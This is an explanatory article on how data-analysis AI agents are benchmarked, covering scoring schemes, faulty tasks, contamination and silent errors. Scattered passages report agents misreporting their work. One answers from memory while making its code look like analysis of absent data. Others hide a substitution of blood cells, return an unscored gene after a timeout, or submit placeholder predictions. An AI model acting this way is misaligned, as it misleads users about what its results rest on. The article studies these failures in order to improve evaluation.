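Here $J$ is the agent's result, $J_{\text{base}}$ a simple baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ a strong human or expert result. Suppose a database query takes 8 seconds in the baseline version and 2 seconds in the expert's. An agent that gets it down to 4 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that reaches half a second scores 2. A query that returns the wrong rows scores 0, even if it is fast.

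The logarithm gives the same credit for each halving of the time. The limit of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average. Without it, one task where the expert had made the code only 0.1% faster would have supplied a third of the total score on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up code.

Dong and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative, a higher pass mark. Requiring models to match the contest winner on ALE-Bench split the top ten of the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task. The graded score worked for both groups. On ALE-Bench, then, their case is strong. The other benchmarks give more mixed results:

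| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with the graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

On MLE-bench, the closest of these to ordinary data science, medals separated the top agents better than the graded score did. Many Kaggle metrics have no natural zero, so Dong and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a linear scale that runs from 0 at the median entry to 1 at the gold threshold. It resembles DA-Code's scale for predictions, except that scores can exceed 1. They attribute the graded score's weaker separation to extreme values in the metrics. Crowded leaderboards may also contribute. OpenAI lists three competitions in which the top and median scores are almost equal, so a tiny improvement can move an agent a long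 way along the scale.

Few of the rescored MLE-bench runs reached gold, so a graded score could add little above that level. That may be changing, since Claude Code with Opus 4.8 won gold in 34 of the 75 competitions. Extra tiers above gold would separate more agents, but they improve the score only if they reflect a difference users care about. A fraction of a point above the gold threshold may not matter to anyone using the predictions.

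The proposal also needs a quantity that can keep improving, such as running time, where an agent can beat an expert. Dong and colleagues found one in only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents that work from a command line. Many data-analysis questions don't have one either, because they ask for a single correct answer, such as a fraud rate. KramaBench gives partial credit for numbers near the reference answer, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a bad method can produce a number that happens to be close. Measuring agents better on such questions requires more tasks, repeated runs and more accurate grading.

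## Faults in the tasks: shortcuts and wrong reference answers

More tasks and repeated runs make a score less dependent on luck, but they don't correct for faulty tasks. Some tasks have a shortcut that lets an agent reach the reference answer without analysing the supplied data, which raises scores. Others have a wrong reference answer or an unclear question, which usually lowers scores because the grader rejects sound work. A benchmark can have both faults, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

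### Remembered answers

A model may have seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. An early demonstration used numpy-100, a set of 100 exercises whose solutions programmers have copied several thousand times on GitHub. In 2022, Lai and colleagues, the team behind DS-1000, gave Codex 20 of these exercises in three forms:

| Form of the exercise | Example of the change | Correct programs |
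|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 72.5% |
| Reworded | "Create a 5x5 matrix" becomes "I need a matrix sized 5x5" | 50.8% |
| Slightly different meaning | Asks for the minimum instead of the maximum | 23.6% |

The changes shouldn't affect a person who understands the exercises. A lower score alone doesn't prove memorisation, since a model can also make mistakes because the wording is unfamiliar. The wrong answers are better evidence, because when the meaning of an exercise was changed, Codex still gave the answer to the original in 36% of cases. With only 20 exercises, the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

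### Answers without the data

In 2026, Nie and colleagues withheld the data files from three benchmarks whose answers should depend on them, and models still answered many of the questions correctly. QRData has questions about statistics and causes, DAEval has short queries about a table, and DiscoveryBench tests whether agents can draw scientific findings from data. On average, accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval.

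It is unclear from the text whether these falls are in percentage points or relative to the original score. An agent that scored 60% on QRData with the files would score about 36% without them if the fall is relative, and about 20% if it is in points. The relative reading seems more likely, because models were found to keep substantial accuracy on all three benchmarks. Large models score around 90% on a cleaned version of DAEval, so a fall of 86.8 points would leave almost nothing. On either reading, DAEval depends on its files far more than the other two benchmarks do.

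Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. For example, a model used only the variable's name to answer "categorical" to the QRData question "Is the smoke variable numerical or categorical?"

For another question, the model had to say which group in an acupuncture trial had a higher percentage of pain-free patients after 24 hours. It searched the folders for a data file and found none. It then typed the trial's figures into its code from memory: 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. The code calculated 23.26% and 4.35%, and the model gave the right answer, so the last few steps, seen alone, would look like an analysis of the data.

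To remove such tasks from DSGym, Nie and colleagues ran five leading models without the files and dropped every task that at least three of them answered correctly. This rule can also remove good tasks. If each model guesses independently and has a chance $p$ of being right, the chance that the filter drops the task is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

That is 50% for a question with two options and 21% for one with three, even if no model knows anything about the subject. For a question that needs a number to four decimal places, it is almost zero.

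The filter also tends to remove questions with predictable answers. An agent asked whether a well-known drug worked in a particular trial should still check the data, even though "yes" is a good guess. Removing these questions leaves the benchmark with a higher share of surprising results than analysts normally see. But the filter keeps a task that only two of the five models have memorised, and a newer model may have memorised it too.

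Changing the data, as Lai and colleagues changed the exercises, would avoid some of these problems. The kidney-stone figures are a common teaching example, so a model may well remember that treatment A is the expected answer. If someone altered the counts in `stones.csv` so that B did better for both small and large stones, an agent that relied on memory would get the answer wrong.

After filtering, every model's accuracy on QRData fell, by up to about 21% of its previous value, and smaller open models lost the most. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier scores had relied partly on shortcuts, but removing easy questions lowers scores anyway. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the filter removes 30 that it got right. Its score drops from 70% to 57% (40 of the remaining 70), even if it had worked out all 30 answers from the data.

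### BixBench and its revised questions

Nie and colleagues also reviewed the tasks by hand and found plain mistakes. One multiple-choice question in QRData offered "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain" as both option A and option B. A question in DAEval required a p-value, but the stored answer didn't contain one.

Faults are harder to see in specialised work. BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse and its collaborators introduced in 2025, tests agents on biological data. It has 205 questions from 61 Jupyter notebooks, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). The questions cover about 20 subject areas, including gene activity, proteins and evolutionary trees (*Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, 2026). Some tasks require the agent to reproduce a published analysis, while others require a new one.

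In BixBench, the agent answers in its own words, and an LLM judge compares the answer with an expert's, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026). Some questions use exact matching or a numerical range instead. When the Harbor team converted BixBench to a common format, they changed the judge's instructions to accept ranges so that the reference answers would pass reliably. Running the reference answers through the grader is an easy check, but it can't show whether those answers are right.

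The first agents tested on BixBench scored about 21%. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports that the best agent had reached only 52.2% by February 2026. This didn't match what the company was hearing from users, so it looked at why agents were failing. Some failures showed a real lack of knowledge, such as confusing genes that had become more active with those that had become less active. But some questions were unclear. One didn't say whether "benign" genetic variants included those classed as "likely benign". And some reference answers were wrong. In one analysis, the author had run already normalised data through DESeq2, which compares gene activity and expects raw counts.

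Phylo then took a sample of the questions, dropped some and reviewed the rest with experts to produce BixBench-Verified-50. It ran the same four agents on both versions:

| Agent | All 205 questions | Revised set of 50 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

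Corrections to the questions can't explain all of this, because Phylo changed the wording or the answer of only 17 of the 50, which could have added at most 34 points to an agent's score on that set. Two agents gained more than that, which suggests that the chosen questions were also easier than the full set, perhaps because Phylo had dropped the worst ones. Running the agents on the original wording of the same 50 questions would separate the two effects. Phylo also has an interest in the results, since it makes Biomni Lab, the agent that came first on both versions and gained the most.

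Newer agents score close to the maximum on the revised set, according to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*. Phylo published the set with notes on every revision, which helps other researchers check the changes but also means future models may see the answers in training.

### An unmentioned filter and an unmentioned covariate

Expert review is slow, so *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do part of it. The paper's tool, BenchGuard, gives a model the task's instructions, reference program, grading code and software settings. The model works out what the task requires, then checks the reference program against it line by line. It also checks whether the grader would accept every valid form of the answer and whether the instructions leave out anything essential. Finally, it merges findings that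 a single fix would resolve and rates how serious each is. A person decides which findings are real.

In one BixBench case, the question asks for the correlation between the length of protein-coding genes and their mean expression, which is a measure of how active they are. The reference program first filters the genes by total expression, a step the question doesn't mention. Six invented genes show what such a filter can do:

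| Gene | Length (thousands of bases) | Mean expression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 |

The correlation across all six genes is −0.04, so length and expression seem unrelated. Without the two inactive genes, it is −0.96. Using only six genes exaggerates the effect of leaving some out, but with a narrow tolerance even a small difference would make an answer fail. The filter is defensible because biologists often leave out inactive genes, but an agent that includes every protein-coding gene is following the question as written.

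The other case asks which genes differ in expression between samples with a disease, labelled ASXL1, and controls. The reference program includes the patient's sex as a covariate, an extra variable that the comparison adjusts for. In simplified form, its model for each gene is

$$\log_2(\text{expression}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{sex} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{condition}$$

and $\beta_2$ is the difference between disease and control among patients of the same sex. The question doesn't mention sex. Suppose a gene has a value of 8 in women and 6 in men, whether or not they have the disease, and that women are three quarters of the disease group but one quarter of the controls. The group averages are then:

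- Disease: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5
- Control: 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5

On this scale, a difference of 1 means that expression is twice as high. An agent that leaves out sex would report that the gene is twice as active in the disease, while the reference program would find no difference. Across thousands of genes, the two methods could produce quite different lists.

This is the same problem as with stone size, and adjusting for sex is probably the better analysis. A careful analyst might do so without being told, so the question isn't obviously at fault. But the data might also include age or laboratory batch, and each combination of covariates could give a different list, while the grader accepts only one.

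Both problems are also among the issues that Phylo's experts fixed. For the covariate, they revised the question to state the requirement. That makes the grading fairer, but an agent no longer has to realise that sex might matter. Phylo says it tried to leave out details that a competent expert could fill in. That aim is sensible, but it relies heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

### How well models find faults

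Tu and colleagues divided the experts' changes to the 17 revised questions into 24 separate issues. In 21 of them, the question was ambiguous or left something out, and in the other three the reference analysis was wrong. Five models ran BenchGuard on all 50 questions:

| Findings counted | Issues matched exactly (of 24) |
|---|---|
| From any of the five models | 20 |
| From at least three of the five | 11 |
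| From Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 |

If partial matches count, the five models together found 23 of the 24. An LLM judge decided what counted as a match. The team checked its exact matches by hand and found no errors, but two other judge models counted 19 and 17 exact matches instead of 20. Several of the authors work at Phylo, which produced the expert revisions, so repeating the test on a benchmark that someone else revised would be useful.

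The audit cost less than $15, but it produced many false alarms. The five models reported 383 findings, including duplicates, and 272 of them (71%) didn't even partly match any expert revision. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand in under an hour. The largest group was 112 complaints about the grading that didn't show any actual harm. Another 48 were objections to defensible scientific choices, and 88 concerned minor clarifications or information that the agent already had.

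The remaining 24 findings pointed to likely faults in five tasks that the experts hadn't revised. In one task, the grader removed the minus sign from negative answers. In another, the reference program dropped two samples that the question never mentioned, and all five models detected the missing samples. Nobody had confirmed these faults, but if they are real, some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

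BenchGuard also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that its authors confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped to review the benchmark's 102 tasks. The instructions for one task named `ecg_1000hz.csv` as the file to analyse, but the reference program used a different file. Another task required drugs to be given in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grader checked for their ordinary names. An agent that followed the instructions would fail. No independent list of faults existed for this benchmark, so the result doesn't show how many BenchGuard missed.

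A more direct check is to have people solve the tasks with only the information the agent receives. Nie and colleagues did this for 90 new bioinformatics tasks in DSGym, accepting a task only if a second expert reached the same answer as its author. In LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, six experts solved all 159 problems in an existing biology benchmark. In one problem, the correct correlation depended heavily on how the analyst normalised the data, though the biological interpretation hardly changed. The grader's tolerance was too narrow to allow for this variation.

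Using models to write graders is riskier. Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Gym*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write grading scripts for 50 scientific tasks and compared them with scripts by PhD students. The two sets of scripts agreed on 87.5% of 424 solutions, but most solutions were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed on 86.1%. The reported error rates imply that the model's scripts accepted 72 solutions, 33 of which failed the human-written scripts. That error rate is high for graders that decide which solutions a model learns from, as they do in D3-Gym.

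### How corrections change scores

Moussa and colleagues also repaired the 12 faulty ScienceAgentBench tasks. The scores of the small open models they tested hardly changed. Qwen3-32B went from 14.7% to 15.0% and Qwen3-8B from 6.5% to 8.2%, while one specially trained version of Qwen3-8B fell from 8.5% to 8.2%. A broken task doesn't lower an agent's score if the agent would have failed it anyway. For an agent that could solve every other task, these 12 could lower the score by almost 12 points.

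The effect was larger on ELT-Bench, where agents build pipelines that collect raw data and turn it into tables for analysis. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) examined 660 table columns that the grader had marked wrong. They blamed the agent for 442 and the benchmark for the other 218. In 156 of those 218, the agent's output was equivalent to the reference but in a different form, such as a country's growth rate given as 0.0441 instead of 4.41. Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions, and 30 had reference values that no reasonable reading of the description could produce. One of these 30 was supposed to identify posts by "the most influential user", but its values fitted only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

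Zanoli and colleagues didn't try to correct the 30 bad columns. Three engineers had independently written queries for them, and on average any two of the engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns. The team therefore deleted these columns, made the grader more flexible and left the ambiguous descriptions alone. The same agent, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then got these results on the benchmark's 203 tables:

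| Version of the benchmark | Tables correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.7% |
| Bad columns deleted | 50 | 24.6% |
| More flexible grader | 61 | 30.0% |
| Both changes | 66 | 32.5% |

A second agent rose from 41 tables to 66, which closed the five-table gap between the two agents. Most of the improvement came from changes to the grader, not the reference values. The audit was more likely to find reasons to raise scores than to lower them, because it covered only columns that had failed. A separate check found no errors in 15 columns that had passed, but that is a small sample.

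Corrections can also lower scores, as Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They studied benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. These tasks are narrower than a full analysis but are graded similarly. They found faults, including ambiguous questions and wrong reference queries, in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. In one BIRD question about grades 1 to 12, the reference query also counted kindergarten pupils.

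Jin and colleagues then took 100 questions from the larger BIRD development set, corrected the 48 that had faults, and reran 16 agents. Twelve scores rose and four fell. CHESS gained the most, going from 62% to 81%. The rankings of these six agents changed by at least five places:

| Agent | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
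| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The small sample probably isn't the main reason the rankings changed after the corrections. With 100 questions, chance can reorder agents whose scores are close, but before the corrections this sample ranked the agents much as the full set of 1,534 questions did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was only 0.32.

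For the average agent, the corrections turned 16.4 failures into passes and 8.0 passes into failures. Some of the lost passes had come from agents making the same mistake as the question's author, such as counting duplicate rows. In other cases, the mistake hadn't changed the answer on the original data. For example, the reference query for finding the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix originally sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". Jin and colleagues added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes, so that a query with this mistake would return the wrong driver and fail.

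## Wrong results that raise no error

A silent error is a wrong result from code that runs normally. Python and SQL raise an error when they can't carry out an operation, such as opening a missing file, but not when the operation makes no sense for the question. The reference query that sorted lap times as text ran normally because sorting text is a valid operation.

Suppose a shop's manager wants the average value of orders from US customers in 2025. An agent could go wrong in several ways:

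- It loads the wrong file, such as an early export that someone has since corrected.
- It selects the wrong rows, such as every order shipped to the US, including gifts from customers abroad.
- It uses the wrong definition, averaging each customer's own average, so that a customer with one order counts as much as a customer with fifty.
- It joins the orders to an address table that has two rows for anyone who has moved, so those customers' orders count twice.

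Each of these produces a believable amount in dollars.

### Two rankings and 25 rows

Yan and colleagues, who built the RADAR harness, describe a run in which an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. An invented version ranks cities by sales and by returned goods:

```python
top_sales = sales.nlargest(5, "sales")
top_returns = returns.nlargest(5, "returns")
table = top_sales.merge(top_returns, how="cross")
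```

The last line pairs every row of the first ranking with every row of the second because it doesn't specify how to match them, so the result has 5 × 5 = 25 rows. If Leeds has the highest sales, it appears five times, once beside each of the five cities with the most returns. The table looks tidy, with sensible column names and no missing values.

Adding up the sales column would give five times the true total. The average would still be right, because every city appears equally often, so a check on averages would find nothing wrong. The remedy is to number the rows of each ranking and pair them by that number:

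```python
top_sales["rank"] = range(1, 6)
top_returns["rank"] = range(1, 6)
table = top_sales.merge(top_returns, on="rank")
```

An inner join can also lose rows, because it keeps only rows that have a match in the other table. In another of Yan and colleagues' cases, this dropped a whole year from the analysis. The code ran without an error and produced a shorter table.

### An audit of 580 failed runs

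Yan and colleagues measured how common such errors were in runs of DS-STAR, an agent that first analyses the files and then repeatedly checks its own plan. DS-STAR attempted 1,054 tasks from KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep, and 580 of its runs scored zero. In 405 of those (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result. In another 84 runs, it delivered nothing.

Yan and colleagues put each silent error into one of five categories:

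1. Wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong period or group of customers
2. Wrong transformation, such as the merge that made 25 rows
3. Wrong calculation
4. Wrong output
5. Fabricated or unsupported data

The count of 405 relies on the benchmarks' reference answers, so a few of the results counted as wrong were probably right. It also leaves out runs that earned partial credit, some of which must have contained silent errors too. Neither point changes the main finding that most of this agent's complete failures gave the user no warning. DS-STAR's own checking didn't prevent this, perhaps because a model that has misread a question tends to check its work against the same misreading.

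### Checking a filter against the data

RADAR compares individual operations with what the agent has already seen of the data. The agent has to submit its work through eight types of command, including one that runs an SQL query and one that lists the values in a column. RADAR can therefore identify which tables and columns a query uses and look up what earlier commands revealed about them.

One of its rules concerns filters on text columns. Let $d$ be the number of different values in a column, leaving out blanks, and let $L$ be the list of values that the inspection command returned. RADAR treats the list as complete only if

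$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = |\text{set}(L)| = d$$

where $\tau$ is the most values the command will list, $|L|$ is the length of the list and $\text{set}(L)$ is the list without duplicates. If the list is complete and a query filters for a value that isn't on it, RADAR rejects the query before it runs and sends back the values that do exist.

This is how RADAR catches a filter for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". But if the agent has seen only 20 of 3,000 city names, the rule allows a filter for "Leeds" even if Leeds wasn't among the 20, because it could be among the other 2,980. The rule can occasionally block a sensible query, such as one that counts orders from Mexico when there are none. The agent then learns from the list that the answer is zero.

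RADAR also rejects column names that don't exist, and it stops a merge of two multi-row tables unless the agent specifies how to pair the rows or confirms that it wants every combination. If a query runs but returns no rows, RADAR reports possible reasons and lets the agent decide, since an empty result can be correct. It skips a check when it lacks the evidence or when the rule doesn't cover the query's structure.

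With the same language model behind both systems, the results on the 1,054 tasks were:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Going by the percentages, transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, which accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement. Errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161, and they make up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

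The rules can detect when a query conflicts with the data, but a query with the wrong scope often causes no conflict. If the question is about North America and the agent filters for "USA", the query passes because "USA" is on the list. Only the wording of the question shows that Canada is missing, and RADAR deliberately leaves the model to interpret the question.

The checks also account for only part of the fall in silent errors, and showing the agent the right material at the start mattered at least as much. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, and to 409 when they instead removed RADAR's opening stage, which finds relevant files and shows the agent extracts from them.

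### Wrong plans and wrong data

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents go wrong mostly by looking in the wrong place, which seems especially likely when a company keeps its data in many systems. Its Data Agent Benchmark has 104 questions over 17 datasets. Every question requires data from at least two databases, often with identifiers that don't match or facts that have to be extracted from free text. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

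A language model, GPT-5, then sorted 196 failed runs into categories that two of the researchers had defined, and a second model repeated the exercise. The shares among completed runs with wrong answers were:

| What went wrong | Sorted by GPT-5 | Sorted by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and data were right, but the code was wrong | 57% | 44% |
| The plan could not have given the right answer | 31% | 42% |
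| The plan was right, but the agent used the wrong data | 11% | 13% |

The two models disagreed about how often the plan was at fault. One of the researchers reviewed 30 of the runs and agreed exactly with GPT-5 on 20. It is therefore unclear whether faulty plans are much rarer than faulty code, but by both models' counts, wrong data was the least common of the three faults.

The agents rarely chose the wrong source, and they could usually find the data without help. They had been given descriptions of the databases and hints about how the data was corrupted, but removing both lowered the success rates by only two to five percentage points.

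This result is consistent with RADAR's, where scope or selection was the largest category. That category includes taking the wrong rows from the right table, while Ma and colleagues' "wrong data" means querying the wrong source despite a sound plan. For example, one agent looked for a book's language in the description column when it was in the "details" column.

Code that carries out a bad plan perfectly can still return the wrong number. For example, an agent might calculate the average rating of a decade's books by averaging each book's average rating. If one book has a single review of 5 and another has 99 reviews that average 3, this gives 4.0, while the average over all 100 reviews is 3.02.

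Faulty code often came from searching text for a pattern. In a cancer dataset, an agent looked for the word "MALE" to identify men. In simplified form:

```python
is_male = df["notes"].str.contains("MALE")
```

Code that labels patients as male if their notes contain "MALE" also labels women as men, because "FEMALE" contains "MALE". In a book dataset, a pattern meant to find the year of publication matched part of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book. Both searches return values of the expected type, so later steps run normally.

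Agents may not look for a problem unless someone has mentioned it. In a dataset on government spending, Ma and colleagues corrupted the contract numbers, for example by changing some zeros to the letter O. When given a hint about this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9. Without the hint, the averages fell to 39.4 and 22.7, and the agents never found the corruption and gave wrong answers. Hints could also do harm, as when an agent working on another dataset abandoned a correct answer because of a warning that applied to other questions.

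*Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026), a note on a talk by Shankar, adds that agents often wrote a plan first and kept following it after the data contradicted it.

### The wrong record, objective or quantity

The strongest agents can make mistakes that are harder to spot than a bad text search. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 210 tasks at a simulated food-delivery company in New York. The researchers work at TextQL, which makes data agents. The simulated company has 81 million orders and a database of 235 tables. The agent acts on its findings, for example by banning accounts, allocating budgets or publishing dashboard tables, and the grader compares the results with the simulator's hidden records. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the tasks.

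Many of the failed runs used sound methods. In one task, the agent had to work out whether discount offers had paid off, separately for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for only seven days, but the membership contract stays open until about three weeks after the decline. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran the task with 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort. In 24 of them, the agent wrongly used the contract dates to determine who was a member. The agent published the right table in only three of the 47.

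Twelve of those 24 runs at least ended each contract on its cancellation date, but they counted 7,664 too many messages as sent to members. That error was less than 1% of the true total of 861,125, yet it was enough to make one of the 31 offers appear to gain money when it had lost money, or the reverse.

The three successful runs checked their definition of a member against a second source, the orders on which the company had applied a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol found that people it had counted as members had placed 1,057 orders without a benefit on one day, and it rebuilt its definition. At a lower effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 did only half of this check, confirming that 99.9% of the orders with a benefit came from people it had counted as members. That would be true even if it had counted far too many people, so the check couldn't reveal the mistake.

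Another task required agents to cut courier bonuses by $9.6 million. GPT-6 Astra cut them where it estimated they bought the least working time. But the company pays these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the higher rates it offers when couriers are scarce, so the agent had pursued the wrong objective. In the simulation, its plan lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved $402,037. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose of the bonuses and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. Both plans met the budget, so a grader that checked only the size of the cut would have passed both.

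The low scores were partly due to information missing from the prompt. When the prompt stated what the bonuses were for and that the company had withheld some at random, the average score over all 47 combinations rose from 18.5 to 61.7. A manager at a real company might already know both facts, but an agent has only the prompt and the data.

The third kind of mistake is measuring the wrong quantity. Agents had to count the location reports that the couriers' app sent each month. An idle courier's app sends one every half hour, but the database keeps only those sent on the hour. In 29 of the 47 runs, the answer for January was 13,575,751, the number of stored reports. The true number was 14,541,453, and the agent found a way to estimate the missing reports in only one run. Running the agent several times and taking the most common answer would have made the wrong number look more reliable.

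GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap, wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, and submitted the count anyway. A person who read that note would have seen the warning, but a program that read only the number would have missed it.

Good validation results can mislead in the same way. In a task about couriers who steal orders, one version of the prompt directed agents to the company's past enforcement decisions. GPT-6 Astra used these decisions as labels, and its model predicted them on later cases with a ROC-AUC of 0.932. But 254 of the 456 couriers the company had never deactivated were also thieves. The agent deactivated one courier and caught none of the 78 thieves it was supposed to find. With a shorter prompt that didn't mention the past decisions, it checked the delivery evidence instead and caught 40.

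### Tables and forecasts that look complete

Argo-Bench also measures how often a result has the right form but wrong content. For dashboard tasks, the grader first checks that a published table has the required columns. Of the 1,750 tables that passed this check, 1,171 (66.9%) scored zero on their values. The figure sounds worse than it is, because one wrong cell is enough for a zero. It also combines strong and weak models at every effort setting. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 84.6 out of 100 on these tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.

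For forecasts, agents had to give a range that they expected to contain the true value 80% of the time. The ranges contained it in 2,040 of 4,553 cases, or 44.8%. Ranges that miss this often are too narrow, though any single miss can be bad luck. Someone who plans a budget around such ranges will be too confident.

A change in minimum pay and a holiday rush made the simulated year harder to forecast. A simple method that repeats the last known value, with a range based on past changes, also fell short of 80%. Outside December, its ranges contained the true value in 21 of 32 series (66%), compared with 44.7% for the models' ranges on the same series. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few series, all from one simulated company, but the models seem to have been more overconfident than the simple method.

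### Gaps in subject knowledge

In specialised fields, an agent can misunderstand the data. Nie and colleagues sampled 50 failed runs from each of four models on DSGym's 90 bioinformatics tasks and identified the main cause of each failure by hand. Depending on the model, 85% to 96% of these failures came from misunderstanding biological concepts or data, or from misusing specialised software. On general data questions, most failures came from poor planning or weak statistics.

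One question concerned three genes and two types of breast cell. GPT-5.1 found two columns whose names matched the cell types and used them to select the cells. Those columns held subtypes, while the main cell type was in a different column, so the agent compared the wrong groups and named the wrong gene.

In another task, Qwen3-Coder had to compare gene activity in blood and lung cells. The file had no cells labelled "blood", so the agent used lymph node cells and didn't mention the substitution in its answer. It got 0.1761, while the reference answer was 0.0668. The experts had used spleen cells for the reference, which Nie and colleagues describe as a common substitute for blood. The spleen may be the better choice, but an agent that only reported that the file had no blood samples would have failed the task despite telling the user something important.

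In a third case, which is closer to fabrication, GPT-5.1 had to score 2,000 genes and name the highest-scoring one, but its calculation ran out of time. The agent then returned the first gene on its unscored list. The answer had the right form, and nothing in it showed that the calculation was unfinished.

Some of the errors in this analysis are open to dispute. In one task, the agent had to delete every row of passenger data without a cabin number and fill in missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". Qwen3-Coder calculated the median before deleting the rows and got 28. The reference answer was 36, the median age of the passengers who remained. Nie and colleagues classified this as a failure to follow instructions, but "all passengers" fits the agent's reading at least as well as the reference answer.

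### Valid predictions that are barely useful

On prediction tasks, an agent can also produce a valid file and stop before it has a good model. On DSGym's harder Kaggle competitions, nine of the ten configurations of larger models submitted a valid file more than 60% of the time. None of them won a medal more than 4.8% of the time, and three never won one.

In one competition, the task was to estimate the position and angle of every car in photographs of streets. GPT-5.1 first calculated the median number of cars per photograph, which was 11, and their median position. It then tried to use an image-processing library that wasn't installed, and two quick attempts to count the cars by other means also failed. The agent then used the medians to predict the same 11 cars, all in the same place, for every test image. The file was valid but beat fewer than 5% of the entrants.

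Nie and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias and found that missing libraries, time limits and software incompatibilities made it worse. Giving GPT-5.1 more reasoning effort improved its results on all the prediction benchmarks.

A simple method isn't always a sign of giving up, though. In a competition to forecast visits to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages, the same model tested several basic methods on past data and chose the median of the last 30 days. Nie and colleagues also classed this as a low-effort method, but its forecasts beat those of just over half of the human entrants.

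## Scoring the analysis plan

A correct output is weak evidence of a good plan. Suppose three agents analyse the kidney-stone file, and the reference answer is "A", from the comparison adjusted for stone size:

- The first agent compares the treatments within each stone size, but its last line picks the lower rate instead of the higher one. It answers "B" and fails.
- The second drops the 343 patients with large stones for no reason and compares the rest. It answers "A" and passes.
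- The third adjusts for stone size with a regression model. It also answers "A" and passes.

Asking for a number instead of a letter would catch the second agent but could also mark a sound analysis wrong. Treatment A's advantage is 5.4 percentage points if the analyst averages over the stone sizes of all 700 patients, and 4.8 points if the average covers only patients who had A. Both calculations are standard, but they answer slightly different questions. A grader that accepts only answers within half a point of one result would reject the other.

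### Comparing choices with experts' choices

One solution is to collect plans from several experts and check whether an agent's choices appear among them. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) does this for 12 research questions, with datasets from published studies and statistics textbooks. One question is whether football players with dark skin are more likely to get red cards than players with light skin.

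Eleven trained analysts worked on the questions independently and recorded three kinds of choice:

1. The variables that matter and the role of each. In the football study, a player's physique might be a control variable, because it could affect how referees see him.
2. The transformations that turn the raw columns into those variables, such as calculating body mass index from height and weight.
3. The statistical model.

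GPT-4 suggested further choices, and the analysts marked each other's choices and the model's as justified or not. Agreement was 80% for the analysts' own variables and 75% for their transformations, but only 13% for GPT-4's variables and 27% for its transformations. After a group discussion to settle differences, the benchmark had 536 accepted choices.

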